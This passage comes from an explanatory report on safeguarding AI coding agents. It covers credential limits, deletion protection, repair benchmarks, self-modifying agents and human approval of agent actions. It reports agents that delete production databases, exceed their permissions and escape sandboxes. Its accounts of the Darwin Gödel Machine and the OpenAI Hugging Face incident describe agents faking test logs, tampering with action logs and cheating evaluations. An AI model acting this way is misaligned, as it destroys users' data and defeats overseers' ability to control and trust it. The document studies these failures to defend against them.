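Both agents would have received an error message if their credentials hadn't permitted deletion. The agent's decision to delete something and the credential that allowed it were therefore both necessary causes of each incident, and there may have been others. Amazon's phrase "user error, not AI error" leaves out the agent's decision. Its emphasis still makes some practical sense, because a company can narrow a role's permissions in an afternoon but can't make an agent's judgment reliable. Fortune (2026) reports that, after later outages, Amazon said publicly that its systems had let a user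 error have a broader impact than it should have. That description is better because it blames the systems as well as the user.

Permissions that are safe enough for people may also be too broad for agents because agents make more changes. Suppose one in 100,000 changes to production is a destructive mistake, whether a person or an agent makes it. An engineer who makes 50 changes a week would make such a mistake about once every 38 years, while a group of agents making 5,000 changes a day would make one about every 20 days.

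### Limiting credentials

To apply least privilege, the shop would start with no permissions, list the actions the task requires, and allow each one only on named parts of the system. For the agent investigating the test database, the result might be:

```
allow  read logs and settings    order-service, orders-db (test)
allow  change password           order-service (test)
deny   everything else
```

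The shop should then test this credential by trying something it is meant to block, such as deleting a spare test database, because a mistake in the rules can give the credential more access than intended.

The provider may not offer a way to limit what a token can do. According to Abdelwahab, Railway's tokens can cover an account, a workspace, a project or one environment within a project. None of these options limits which operations the token can perform, so a token restricted to PocketOS's production environment might still have been able to delete the database. Crane also wants limits on individual operations, such as a token that can only change domains.

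Agents also don't always stop when they are denied access. The problem at PocketOS began when a credential didn't work and the agent looked for another. Limiting the permissions on the credential an agent receives therefore isn't enough if its workspace contains old tokens, password files or the engineer's saved logins. GitHub's Copilot agent avoids much of this risk by working in a temporary environment without access to the secrets that CI uses.

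Short-lived credentials make forgotten tokens less dangerous. The shop could have a service issue a one-hour token when a task starts, so that a copy left in a file is soon useless. Railway offers something similar through its server for AI tools. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent can access, and the agent gets a short-lived token that isn't stored on the user's machine. An agent can still do damage before its token expires, though, since a deletion can take as little as nine seconds.

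### Separate accounts and deletion protection

The shop can also keep test and production in separate cloud accounts, with different logins and no shared storage. If an agent confuses the two and tries to delete a production database with a test credential, the production account rejects the request. Labelling an environment "test" within a shared account doesn't give this protection, because a credential for the whole account works in both environments. The separation fails if someone leaves a production token in the test workspace.

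Deletion protection is a database setting. While it is on, the provider refuses to delete the database, even if the agent's credential would otherwise allow it. Only a role the agent doesn't have should be able to turn the setting off, because otherwise the agent could turn it off and then delete the database.

With delayed deletion, the system accepts a request to delete something but carries it out later. Abdelwahab describes Railway's system as marking the volume for deletion and setting a time to delete it. Since the PocketOS incident, the API has had the same 48-hour delay as the dashboard. The service may still stop working until somebody notices and cancels the deletion. If an agent deletes a volume at 4 p.m. on a Friday, the delay ends at 4 p.m. on Sunday, before most people are back at work, so the shop also needs an alert that reaches someone at the weekend.

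### A plan that replaces a database

Infrastructure-as-code tools can preview a change. They compare the files describing the infrastructure with what exists and produce a plan, which lists everything they would create, alter or delete. Nothing changes until a person or an automatic process applies the plan.

Suppose a security scanner complains that the shop's orders database isn't encrypted, and an agent proposes this fix:

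```
  database "orders" {
    size_gb   = 200
-   encrypted = false
+   encrypted = true
  }
```

The edit looks harmless, and even responsible. But suppose the shop's cloud provider can only encrypt a database when creating it. The plan would then look something like this:

```
-/+ database "orders"            must be replaced
      encrypted: false -> true   (forces replacement)
      address:   db-4417 -> (known after apply)

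  ~  service "order-service"     update in place
      database_address: db-4417 -> (known after apply)

Plan: 1 to add, 1 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

The symbol `-/+` means that the tool will destroy the existing database and create a new one, which will be encrypted but empty. Once the usual scripts have created its tables, the shop can take orders again and error rates may look normal, but every earlier order is gone. CI wouldn't reveal the problem, because it creates a new test database for each run and fills it with invented orders.

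It is safer for the agent to first add an encrypted database next to the old one, with a plan that reads "1 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy". The shop then copies the orders across, pauses the checkout briefly to copy the last few, and switches the order service to the new database. It deletes the old database only after someone has checked that all the orders arrived.

All of this depends on somebody noticing the replacement, which a tired reader could easily miss in a plan with 60 routine changes. The shop should therefore also have a program reject any plan that deletes or replaces a database unless a named person has approved that specific step. The program should then apply exactly the approved plan, because a new plan made ten minutes later could include someone else's changes.

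The deployment process should hold the credential that can apply plans, and the agent's credential should only let it produce them. Otherwise the agent can make changes without a plan. Railway's dashboard collected changes for review before they took effect, but the agent at PocketOS bypassed that review by sending its request directly to the API.

Abdelwahab also says that Railway's built-in agent submits destructive operations for review before carrying them out. In an unconfirmed report, *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, the customer johanstivenrengifo says the agent deleted the database and its disk after being asked to analyse a connection error.

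### What the safeguards would have stopped

Amazon hasn't published the exact permissions or commands involved, so the answers for Kiro are less certain than those for PocketOS.

| Safeguard | Kiro | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Would have stopped the deletion if the role allowed repairs only | Would have stopped it if the token allowed domain changes only |
| Short-lived credentials | Probably no effect, since the engineer's role was in active use | Would have stopped it if the token had already expired |
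| Separate test and production accounts | Probably no effect, since the agent was changing a live service | Would have stopped it if the agent could find no production token |
| Deletion protection or delay | Could have stopped it, unless the role could turn the protection off | Protection would have stopped it; a delay would have made it reversible |
| Plan read before it is applied | Would have revealed the deletion if Kiro had to use a plan | No effect while the token allowed direct deletion |

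Deletion protection is probably the best place to start, because it only requires a company to know which databases it must not lose, whereas least privilege requires it to predict what access each task will need. Amazon's response included mandatory peer review for production access.

### How well agents repair live systems

If agents are good at repairs, restricting them delays some repairs until a person is available. Early results were poor even for writing infrastructure files. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) found that models alone produced correct files for 20.8% to 30.2% of 153 tasks. Current models are much better, and newer benchmarks test them on repairing running systems.

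*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, May 2026) tested agents on 90 faults in applications running on Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines and restarts them if they stop. The best agent, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, both diagnosed and repaired 60.7% of the faults, or 53.7% when the researchers added unrelated disturbances. On 13 problems of kinds absent from earlier benchmarks, it managed 28.2% without the disturbances and 48.7% with them, a reversal that suggests 13 problems are too few for precise figures. When the fault was a failing disk, the agents blamed the application and did not check the disk in any of the runs the researchers examined.

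Agents often fixed problems they had misunderstood. Depending on the agent, 22% to 62% of runs with a wrong diagnosis still ended in a successful repair. Some agents corrected themselves along the way, while others applied a familiar remedy to a familiar symptom. Clark and colleagues also note that repeatedly restarting programs could "solve" 8 of 18 repair problems in an older benchmark without fixing the defect. This may help explain why agents delete and recreate things, since doing so clears many faults whatever their cause, which is often good enough on a test system.

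Fu and colleagues tested newer models in October 2026, with 3,000 runs on 20 faults. A repair had to keep working under continued traffic, survive a restart or a repeat of the trigger, and leave protected data and settings alone. The best configuration, using GPT-6 Astra, succeeded 64.3% of the time. Of 1,948 failures, 448 involved changing a setting that the task didn't allow the agent to change, and most of those changes were outside the part of the system with the fault. These agents already had narrow credentials, so even a carefully limited credential can permit more than the task requires. However, the checks were hidden, and the agents may not have known every limit.

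Agents took every action in the reference solution in 1,638 runs, but 41% of those runs still failed. In about half of these failures, the agent stopped before the system had recovered. In most of the others, it broke a safety rule, for example by fixing a limit on database connections and then raising it too far. More reasoning didn't reliably help. The highest reasoning setting scored 4.6 percentage points above the lowest, which is within the margin of error, and cost 2.3 times as much.

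Systems in continuous operation are harder still, because new faults arrive before the agent has dealt with the old ones. In *SRE-Marathon* (2026), the best score was 41.3 out of 100. Agents often located the faults but rarely repaired them in time as the load grew.

None of these three results compares agents with people, but Fu and colleagues cite a test that does. In DBA-Bench, which uses live databases, human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the faults, while the best automated system safely repaired 17.9%. This is evidence against treating an agent like a careful engineer with the same permissions, though the gap may be smaller for newer models or other kinds of system.

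In Clark and colleagues' experiments, 60% to 72% of agents' tool calls were read-only Kubernetes commands, which inspect a system without changing it. Agents typically ran 19 to 28 of these commands before first attempting a repair. A company can therefore let an agent investigate with a read-only credential, then issue a second one for the repair that covers only the faulty component and expires within minutes. If the agent at PocketOS had held only a read-only credential, with no access to other tokens, it could still have reported that the test environment's credential was wrong.

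## Agents that change their own operating environment

A read-only credential limits an agent only as long as the agent can't replace it with a broader one. Tests, time limits and instructions likewise limit an agent only as long as it can't change them. Agents now edit all of these, sometimes because somebody asked and sometimes to get past an obstacle. A faulty change to the operating environment can make every later agent's work worse, or keep the shop from noticing that it is worse, whereas a faulty change to the shop's order form affects the customers who use the form.

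### Four kinds of change

These changes fall into four kinds, one for each part of the operating environment.

| What changes | Example at the online shop | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | A script that fills the test database with invented orders | Later agents rely on a script with a bug |
| Checks | A CI edit that moves the slow postcode tests to a nightly run | Faulty changes merge before the tests run |
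| Limits (permissions, time, spending, network) | Read access to the courier's test account | The agent can see or do more than its task needs |
| Instructions and memory | A note that the payment test is unreliable | Later agents dismiss a real fault |

The effect of a change matters more than the type of file changed. A script that reruns the tests until they pass looks like a tool, but it alters a check, as does a note that tells later agents to skip the payment test. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) adds that the same text may be harmless within one conversation, unsafe once an agent stores it, and critical once it becomes a rule in an automated workflow.

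### What agents gain by improving their own tools

The simplest argument for allowing such changes is that they save time. Suppose the shop has no script for creating test orders, and each of 100 agent runs a day spends ten minutes creating them by hand. That wastes almost 17 hours of agent time a day, when any of those agents could write the script in a few minutes. OpenAI's engineers relied on this ability when they had Codex build whatever tool or rule it was missing. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which revises its own tools while working on a programming task, without waiting for an engineer to ask.

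The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a more ambitious version. Its name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement. Such proofs are out of reach for most real changes, so the Darwin Gödel Machine uses tests instead. It starts with one coding agent that has a command line and a basic editor. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent receives the logs of its own test runs, proposes an improvement and edits its own Python code to make it. The system then runs the new version on a coding benchmark and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. The language model stays the same throughout, so all gains come from changes to the harness.

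After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, which uses bugs from real projects, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% of tasks solved. On Polyglot, a set of smaller tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The gains came from mundane changes that agents learned to make, such as replacing a particular piece of text instead of overwriting the whole file, or making several attempts and having a model choose the best one.

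The gains also carried over to a model the system hadn't used. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original harness solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent wrote every modification. Its gains soon tapered off, which suggests that improving the agent that writes the modifications helps.

Today's models start from much higher scores, so the same tools would probably add less now. Part of the apparent gain may also come from selection, because the top scorer among many candidates is likely to be not only good but also lucky or unusually well suited to the tasks used to compare them. The best agent improved by 24 points on the 50 Polyglot tasks that the researchers used for this comparison, but by only 16.5 points on the full benchmark.

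The agents could not change the archive or the method for choosing agents from it. In *Hyperagents* (2026), a successor to that system, agents can also rewrite the procedure that generates later modifications. Each such extension gives agents more room to improve and leaves less of the system fixed.

### The argument against unrestricted change

The argument for keeping some parts fixed has four premises:

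1. A team accepts an agent's work when the checks accept it.
2. An agent that can change anything in its operating environment can change the checks.
3. Agents sometimes do this when it is the easiest way to finish.
4. The changes last, and they govern later runs.

If all four are true, acceptance eventually stops being evidence of good work. This can happen without any agent intending it, since even an agent that moves slow tests to a nightly run to save time contributes to it.

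Acceptance is evidence that a change is good only to the extent that the checks accept good changes more often than bad ones, so it becomes weaker evidence gradually as the checks are loosened. Suppose 800 of 1,000 changes are good and 200 are bad. If the checks accept 792 of the good ones and 20 of the bad ones, 97.5% of accepted changes are good. If somebody loosens the checks so that 100 bad changes get through, the figure drops to 89%. If 198 get through, it drops to 80%, the same as if the team accepted everything, and acceptance is no longer evidence that a change is good.

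### Evidence other than the checks

One objection to the first premise is that few teams rely on automatic checks alone. Colleagues also try out the product, customers complain, and the shop would find out within minutes if its checkout stopped working.

These sources are best at finding obvious faults, and mostly find them after release. For example, a customer whose delivery note loses its last 20 characters may never learn why the parcel was left behind the wrong door. People also give each change less attention as agents produce more, and at OpenAI many changes were merged without human review. An agent with unrestricted access could also edit the thresholds that trigger production alerts, which are part of the checks too.

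### Keeping the checks out of reach

The second premise fails if the parts of the environment are separated. The shop can let an agent write scripts without letting it edit CI, because different files can have different permissions. This is the best of the objections because separation keeps most of the benefit of self-made tools. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's main results, for example, the agents rewrote their tools while the procedure that selected the agents stayed fixed, and the gains held up on other models.

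A smaller experiment with the same system shows that separation can fail even when no agent edits the check. The model sometimes wrote out a command and a plausible result without running anything. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, the Tokyo company that worked on the system, describes a log of passing unit tests that had never run. The fake log became part of the agent's context, and the agent continued as if its changes had passed.

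Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 150 rounds, scoring agents on how well they avoided such inventions, up to a maximum of 2.0. One agent reached 1.67 by honest means, including removing made-up tool use from its output. Another reached 2.0 after only two modifications without solving the problem. It had ignored explicit instructions and changed what was recorded in its own logs, which the detector depended on. A program that adopted the highest scorer would have chosen this agent over the one that scored 1.67.

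The agents could not see the detector's code when they made these modifications. They gamed the score more often when they could see it, so hiding the code helped, but the detector still relied on evidence that the agents produced. A check is separate from an agent only if its inputs are separate too, so the shop's CI should run the tests itself rather than read a results file written by the agent's script.

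Sakana AI credits the discovery to the archive, which keeps a traceable record of every modification. Such a record works as long as agents can't edit it and someone checks it.

### How often agents loosen their own checks and limits

The third premise is a claim about frequency, and the evidence for it comes mostly from unusual conditions.

An early case is Sakana AI's AI Scientist, a system for automating machine-learning research. In 2024 the company reported that when an experiment ran past its time limit, the system sometimes tried to extend the limit in the code instead of making the experiment faster. The consequences were minor, and today's agents are far more capable. But the AI Scientist didn't need a sophisticated plan, because the limit was in a file it could edit and raising it was less work than speeding up the experiment.

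The most serious case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got past both restrictions, shared their findings on an unauthorised message board, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

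Most of the agents had already obtained the answers by cheating, but believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found them. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research studied the agents' records and found that nearly all of the agents' effort went into making the answers look legitimate, including a large project to alter the logs of their actions (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI's scoring program didn't check the method, so this effort didn't improve their scores.

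Agents also entered OpenAI's own systems. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) describes two such intrusions on 19 July. In one, agents tampered with the company's cloud environment. According to OpenAI, agents also gained full administrator access to a research cluster that supported its virtual machines. In this incident, agents broke through the limits on their work and altered the record of that work, both without permission.

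The incident is weak evidence of how often an ordinary coding agent would do the same. The task was to break into software, some agents had far more reasoning time than customers can buy, and OpenAI had left out many of its usual safeguards. OpenAI later measured how readily a model compromised infrastructure in this kind of test, and found that its production harness and instructions could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. Some agents saw the message board and refused to take part. However, Insurance Journal reports that agents also cheated on tests unrelated to hacking, which Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research finds more worrying than cheating on hacking tests alone.

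The hundredfold reduction supports the case for restricting changes because it came from the harness and the instructions, which an agent with unrestricted access to its environment could rewrite.

Even a low error rate is more worrying when the errors are lasting changes than when they are one-off mistakes. Suppose one run in 1,000 leaves behind a change that weakens a check, and an organisation has 200 runs a day. The chance of getting through a 30-day month without such a change is 0.999⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.25%. If nobody notices the change, all later runs are subject to the weaker check.

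### How long the changes last

Many changes disappear quickly, which is an objection to the fourth premise. The shop deletes an agent's workspace when the task ends, along with any script or setting the agent didn't submit. Version control can restore an older CI file.

Records that agents store for later use tend to last longer. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how old records can affect new work. A stored preference can silently set a command's options, an old password can still grant access after its owner meant it to lapse, and a summary from months ago can override newer evidence because the search system ranks it higher. The survey covers 435 works and finds that research has focused more on accumulating and retrieving such records than on governing or undoing them.

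OpenAI's message board began in much the same way. The company found that unauthorised communication often started when one agent left a note or file in an outside system as a memory aid, and others came across it. In early July OpenAI rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the board, but by 8 July agents had set up another. They still faced hard tasks and could still store messages.

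Training can also teach a model to cheat, and deleting files or restoring settings doesn't reverse that. During a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident, OpenAI found a growing number of attempts to look for hidden files and evaluation code. Training then reinforced this behaviour, which may have made the model more likely to do similar things in July.

Useful changes last just as long as harmful ones. A script that saves 17 hours a day is worth having only if later agents can use it, so banning lasting changes would lose most of the benefit. Organisations could instead decide more carefully which changes last.

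### Letting the agent propose and something else adopt

An agent can propose any change, provided that something outside its control decides whether to adopt it. Adopting a change means including it in the starting environment for later runs. For example, an agent may use a new script in its own workspace immediately, but the next agent gets the script only after it is adopted.

The agent must not be able to control the final decision or edit the adopting program, its settings, the tasks it uses as tests or the record of its decisions. The adopting program has to collect its own evidence; otherwise, an agent could again mislead it through the logs. It should also assess a frozen copy of the change, because an agent that can edit its proposal after the tests could get one version approved and another adopted.

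Chen and colleagues distinguish evidence that a change is useful from permission to use it more widely. A shortcut that worked on one task is worth considering for others, but the conditions that made it safe may be missing there. For example, an agent can safely check the addresses of invented customers by sending them to an outside website, but doing the same with real customers' addresses discloses personal data.

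The adopter could be a program instead of a person. For the script, the program could run a few tests and check that the script uses no new permissions. Agents could even write this program, as long as someone else installs it with a credential the agents don't have. A person must ultimately be responsible for the rules of adoption, but those rules should change far less often than the tools.

### A simulated test of two adoption rules

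How strict a program should be in adopting an agent's updates depends on how reliable its measurements are. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) examines this with a simulation of 3,000 campaigns per condition. In each campaign, an agent proposes ten updates to itself. Each update is equally likely to be good, with a true gain of 25 points out of 100, or harmful, with a true loss of 10 points. The program that scores the updates may be biased in favour of new versions.

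Both rules try to adopt only updates that gain at least 5 points, and both guard against luck. From the measured gain they subtract

margin for chance = √(2 × ln(1/e) ÷ n)

where n is the number of test tasks and e is the risk of error that the rule allows for that measurement. (The formula uses a scale from 0 to 1, so a margin of 0.02 is 2 points.) Lonkar makes e smaller with each new proposal, because an agent that proposes enough useless updates will eventually get lucky with one.

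The naive rule stops there. The stricter rule also has a trusted method, such as an exact test or human graders who don't know which version they are grading, score a separate sample. It compares these scores with the program's to estimate the bias, and subtracts the highest plausible value. With a true bias of 25 points and 20,000 tasks in each sample, typical figures for the first update are:

| | Harmful update | Good update |
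|---|---|---|
| True effect | −10 | +25 |
| Effect as measured, with the bias | +15 | +50 |
| After subtracting the margin for chance (2.2) | +12.8 | +47.8 |
| After also subtracting the highest plausible bias (29.4) | −16.6 | +18.4 |

The naive rule uses the third row and adopts both updates, since both appear to gain more than 5 points. The stricter rule uses the last row and adopts only the good one.

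With this bias, the naive rule adopted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of the 3,000 campaigns, and the stricter rule did so in none. About three campaigns in 3,000 would contain no harmful update by chance, so the naive rule probably adopted one in every campaign that contained any. The count was the same whether the test used 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 tasks, because a larger sample reduces random error but not the bias. With a bias of only 10 points, a harmful update appears to bring no gain, and both rules reject it.

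The stricter rule misses some good updates when samples are small. With 5,000 tasks per sample and a bias of 25 points, it adopted 65.7% of the good updates, while the naive rule adopted them all. With 20,000 tasks it missed none. At the smaller size, it adopted 52.6% with no bias and 76.2% with a bias of 10 points. That spread is odd, because the rule subtracts any measured bias, and Lonkar's formulas imply a rate of about two-thirds in all three cases. The general pattern is therefore more trustworthy than the exact rates.

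The stricter rule also works only if the estimate of the bias is representative. In another test, Lonkar set the true bias at 25 points but gave the trusted method a sample in which the bias was only 5. The rule adopted harmful updates in all 3,000 campaigns. This could happen at the shop if the graders saw only simple orders and the update caused scoring errors only on complicated ones.

Lonkar didn't test a real agent, and chose the sizes of the gains, losses and biases in the simulation. It therefore shows how a rule that looks careful can fail, but not how often real scoring programs are this biased. Real ones can be, since the Darwin Gödel Machine's detector gave its highest score to an agent that hadn't solved the problem.

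Few companies could follow the stricter rule in full. Lonkar's conservative formula requires 84,564 observations for a single measure before an update that beats the threshold by 10 points is reasonably sure of adoption, and 231,929 for the hundredth such update. Zhang and colleagues tested even their most promising agents on only 200 SWE-bench tasks, where the margin for chance alone would be about 22 points. A smaller team can still use new tasks for each decision, compare the scoring program with a trusted method on a sample, and decline to adopt an update when the result is unclear.

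The framework also guards against small losses that add up. If a rule allowed each update to be one point worse than the previous version at handling refunds, the agent could be 20 points worse after 20 updates without breaking the rule. Lonkar therefore compares each update with a fixed earlier version on important abilities. If the tolerance is 2 points, the total loss stays within 2 points however many updates follow. If the team later adopts newer versions as the reference, each replacement adds its own tolerance, so three replacements at 1 point each would raise the maximum loss to 5 points.

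### Four changes at the shop

Lonkar suggests sorting changes by risk before testing them, so that nobody can reclassify a change after seeing a good result. The shop could handle its four examples as follows.

The script that creates test orders needs the least scrutiny. A program can run it in an empty workspace, confirm that it touches only the test database, and add it to the shared tools. But if tests use the orders it creates, an agent could make a test easier, deliberately or not, by leaving out orders with long notes or foreign addresses. The script is then part of the checks, and the shop should treat it like the CI edit.

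For the CI edit, the shop has to evaluate the proposed configuration against the existing one, because the new configuration's own results can't show that it is good enough. The shop can plant 50 faults in copies of the code and count how many each version catches before a merge. If the old version catches 46 and the new one 42, moving the postcode tests to the night would let four more of these faults reach the main branch. Whoever is responsible for the checkout can then decide whether the time saved is worth that. The shop should use new faults each time and compare the result with a fixed earlier configuration, so that small reductions don't add up unnoticed.

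The wording of the memory note matters. "Payment test is unreliable, rerun if it fails" is an instruction based on one agent's experience. A safer version would be "3 November: payment test timed out in 2 of 40 runs on unchanged code. Expires 3 December." Later agents can compare this with what they see, and a test that suddenly fails every time clearly doesn't fit the description. Chen and colleagues make the same distinction when they write that permission to store something isn't permission for it to act as an instruction. The shop can let agents store dated observations freely, but should require a pull request to turn one into a rule in AGENTS.md. Neither the observation nor the rule should change what CI accepts.

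The agent should never adopt a permission change that widens its own access, however much it would improve the results. Lonkar treats permissions as mandatory conditions that a high score can't outweigh. If the agent needs to read the courier's test account, it can report which action the system refused and the narrowest permission that would let it proceed. Someone responsible for the account can then grant that permission for this task, with an expiry time, using a credential that the agent doesn't have.

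Giving up permissions is usually safer than gaining them, so an organisation could let an agent drop its own access automatically. It shouldn't let the agent reduce access for other people or services. If an agent removes the monitoring service's permission to read its logs, the change looks like an application of least privilege, but the organisation can no longer see what the agent does.

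## Human approval and review of agents' changes

When an agent asks for wider access or proposes a looser check, a careful organisation has a person decide. The organisation can involve that person at three points, and a refusal has a different effect at each.

With prior approval, an agent can't take an action until somebody allows it. If the shop's agent tries to add the delivery-note column to the production database, the harness shows an engineer the command and runs it only if the engineer approves. In review, someone checks a finished change, usually a pull request, before it reaches customers. In monitoring, someone watches error rates and complaints after the change is live, and can limit the damage but not prevent it.

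An engineer approving an agent's command may see only one line and has to work out its effects. A reviewer sees all the code but not how it behaves with real customer orders. Whoever monitors the release sees that behaviour, but only after the change has reached customers.

Having a person approve every change keeps a system under human control only if that person has time to look at the change, understands it, sometimes refuses, and decides before it takes effect. If any of these conditions is missing, the change is recorded as approved even though nobody really decided on it.

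### Time to look

Anthropic merges more than 30,000 changes a day. Reviewing them for five minutes each would take 2,500 hours, or a full working day for about 310 people with no other duties. If weekends are as busy as weekdays and each reviewer works five days a week, nearly 440 reviewers would be needed.

Five minutes is also optimistic. *A practical guide to risk-based code review* (Buenahora, 2026) cites a study of 2,500 reviews at Cisco, from before AI wrote code, in which reviewers caught far fewer defects when they read faster than about 500 lines an hour. The median agent pull request in LinearB's *Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* (2026) has 89 lines, which would take about 11 minutes to read at that speed. If Anthropic's changes were that size, it would need about 670 reviewers. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* puts the average price of an automated review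 at $15 to $25, so having agents review 30,000 changes a day would cost customers at least $450,000 a day.

Few companies work at this scale. The shop could review 40 changes a day in three hours and twenty minutes, if a reviewer had that much time. In LinearB's 2025 data, a quarter of agents' pull requests waited more than 1,055 minutes (about 17.5 hours) for a reviewer to start, while a quarter of those written without AI waited more than 201 minutes. Once a reviewer had started, the gap was much smaller, at 382 minutes for agents' pull requests and 252 for those written without AI.

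Teams merged 32.7% of agents' pull requests within 30 days, compared with 84.4% of people's. Reviewers may have been rejecting bad work, but LinearB, which sells tools for managing reviews, also suggests neglect as a cause. Many agents' pull requests have no owner who pushes to get them merged, and teams often give agents low-priority work. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that some studies find lower acceptance rates for agents than for people, while another finds higher rates for Claude and Codex.

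Open-source projects have similar queues. *PR Count increase as of May 2026* (2026), a post from the machine-learning project PyTorch, shows the number of pull requests submitted rising much faster than the number merged. Its author suspects that many of the new pull requests are poor, and that review was already limiting how many could be merged before the increase.

Some teams respond by merging without review. *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026), from the engineering analytics vendor Faros, compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. Pull requests merged with no review from a person or an agent rose by 31.3%. That is a relative increase, so a team that merged 10% of its pull requests unreviewed might now merge 13%. If Faros counted pull requests rather than shares, the unreviewed share would have risen by only about 13%, to roughly 11% for the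 same team, because merges per developer also rose by 16.2%. Agents opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests in the data, so the finding is mostly about people who use AI tools and submit the results themselves.

Amplifying examined 268 agent-written pull requests that public projects merged in July and August 2026, and found no human reviewer on 54.5% of them. The person who ran the agent may still have checked some of these before merging them. At OpenAI, where human review was optional, a pull request with no recorded human reviewer could likewise have been read by someone or by no one.

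### Understanding the change

Reviewers can spend an hour on a change and still not know what it will do. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026), David Loker of CodeRabbit, a company that sells AI code review, described an assistant that wrote valid-looking code based on a wrong assumption about the company's systems. The code might have passed a quick review, but it would have brought down the production database. A reviewer could not have seen from the code alone that the assumption was wrong.

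Reviewers seem to find it harder to reach a decision on AI-generated code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The extra rounds could come from confusion or from care, and the count alone is not enough to tell which.

Code review also used to spread knowledge of the code through a team. According to @IT, nobody on the team that builds Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, understands the whole product, and the team thinks nobody needs to. When somebody wants to understand a part, Claude writes an explanation in a few minutes. This works for questions about what the code does, but somebody who read an accurate explanation still wouldn't learn from it that an agent had misread the courier's limit.

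For many operations, an approver needs to know the consequences more than to understand every line. An engineer would learn very little from "Delete volume 7f3a", but most people would stop if they read "delete the disk that holds all production orders; newest separate backup is three months old". The approval tool should get those facts from the cloud provider, because the agent may be wrong about what it is deleting.

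### Refusing, at least sometimes

Claude Code used to ask users for permission before most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. The likely cause is approval fatigue, where people who answer many routine requests stop reading them.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are fatigued. If 10 of 1,000 commands are dangerous, a careful user could refuse all 10, refuse another 20 out of caution, and still approve 97%. Testing whether users notice dangerous commands requires showing them some.

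Anthropic studied whether 1,053 paid testers would refuse a dangerous permission request from an agent. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were working in a test environment, with none of their own data at risk, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace most of these requests with auto mode, in which a model decides whether to allow or block each action.

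Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 that it missed. Asking one of these testers after the automatic check would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, while interrupting them hundreds of times. A person asked only about the few doubtful cases would probably do better. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, which suggests that people think about a request when it is rare and covers something they care about.

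Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it treated a user's request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the branch's history. People make this mistake too, so an approval should name the action and its target, and approving one deletion shouldn't count as permission for the next.

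People become less likely to check each step as they gain experience with an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) attributes this to steadily growing trust, though some users may be changing settings they never liked. New users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, according to the study's figures as reported in Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some had moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

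The study also estimated that, among agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Complex tasks have more steps, which makes approving each step less practical, but they are also the tasks most likely to need an approver.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for the same decline in pull-request reviews. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests written by agents, and compared each person's earlier reviews with their later ones. The share of reviews that approved the change rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share that requested changes halved, from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between reviewers' earliest tenth of reviews and their latest tenth. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects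 fell over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern best, because reviewers who had only learned to trust agents would still inspect the code as closely. But comments are a poor measure of how closely reviewers read. A reviewer who reads every line will still comment less on a better pull request, and all four agents in the main comparison received updates during the study. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which probably reflects a longer queue rather than slower reading. Planting known faults in a sample of pull requests, as Anthropic did with commands, would show whether reviewers were still inspecting the code.

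### Deciding before the effect

Many users are never asked to approve an agent's actions. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips all permission requests, and since August 2026 new sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

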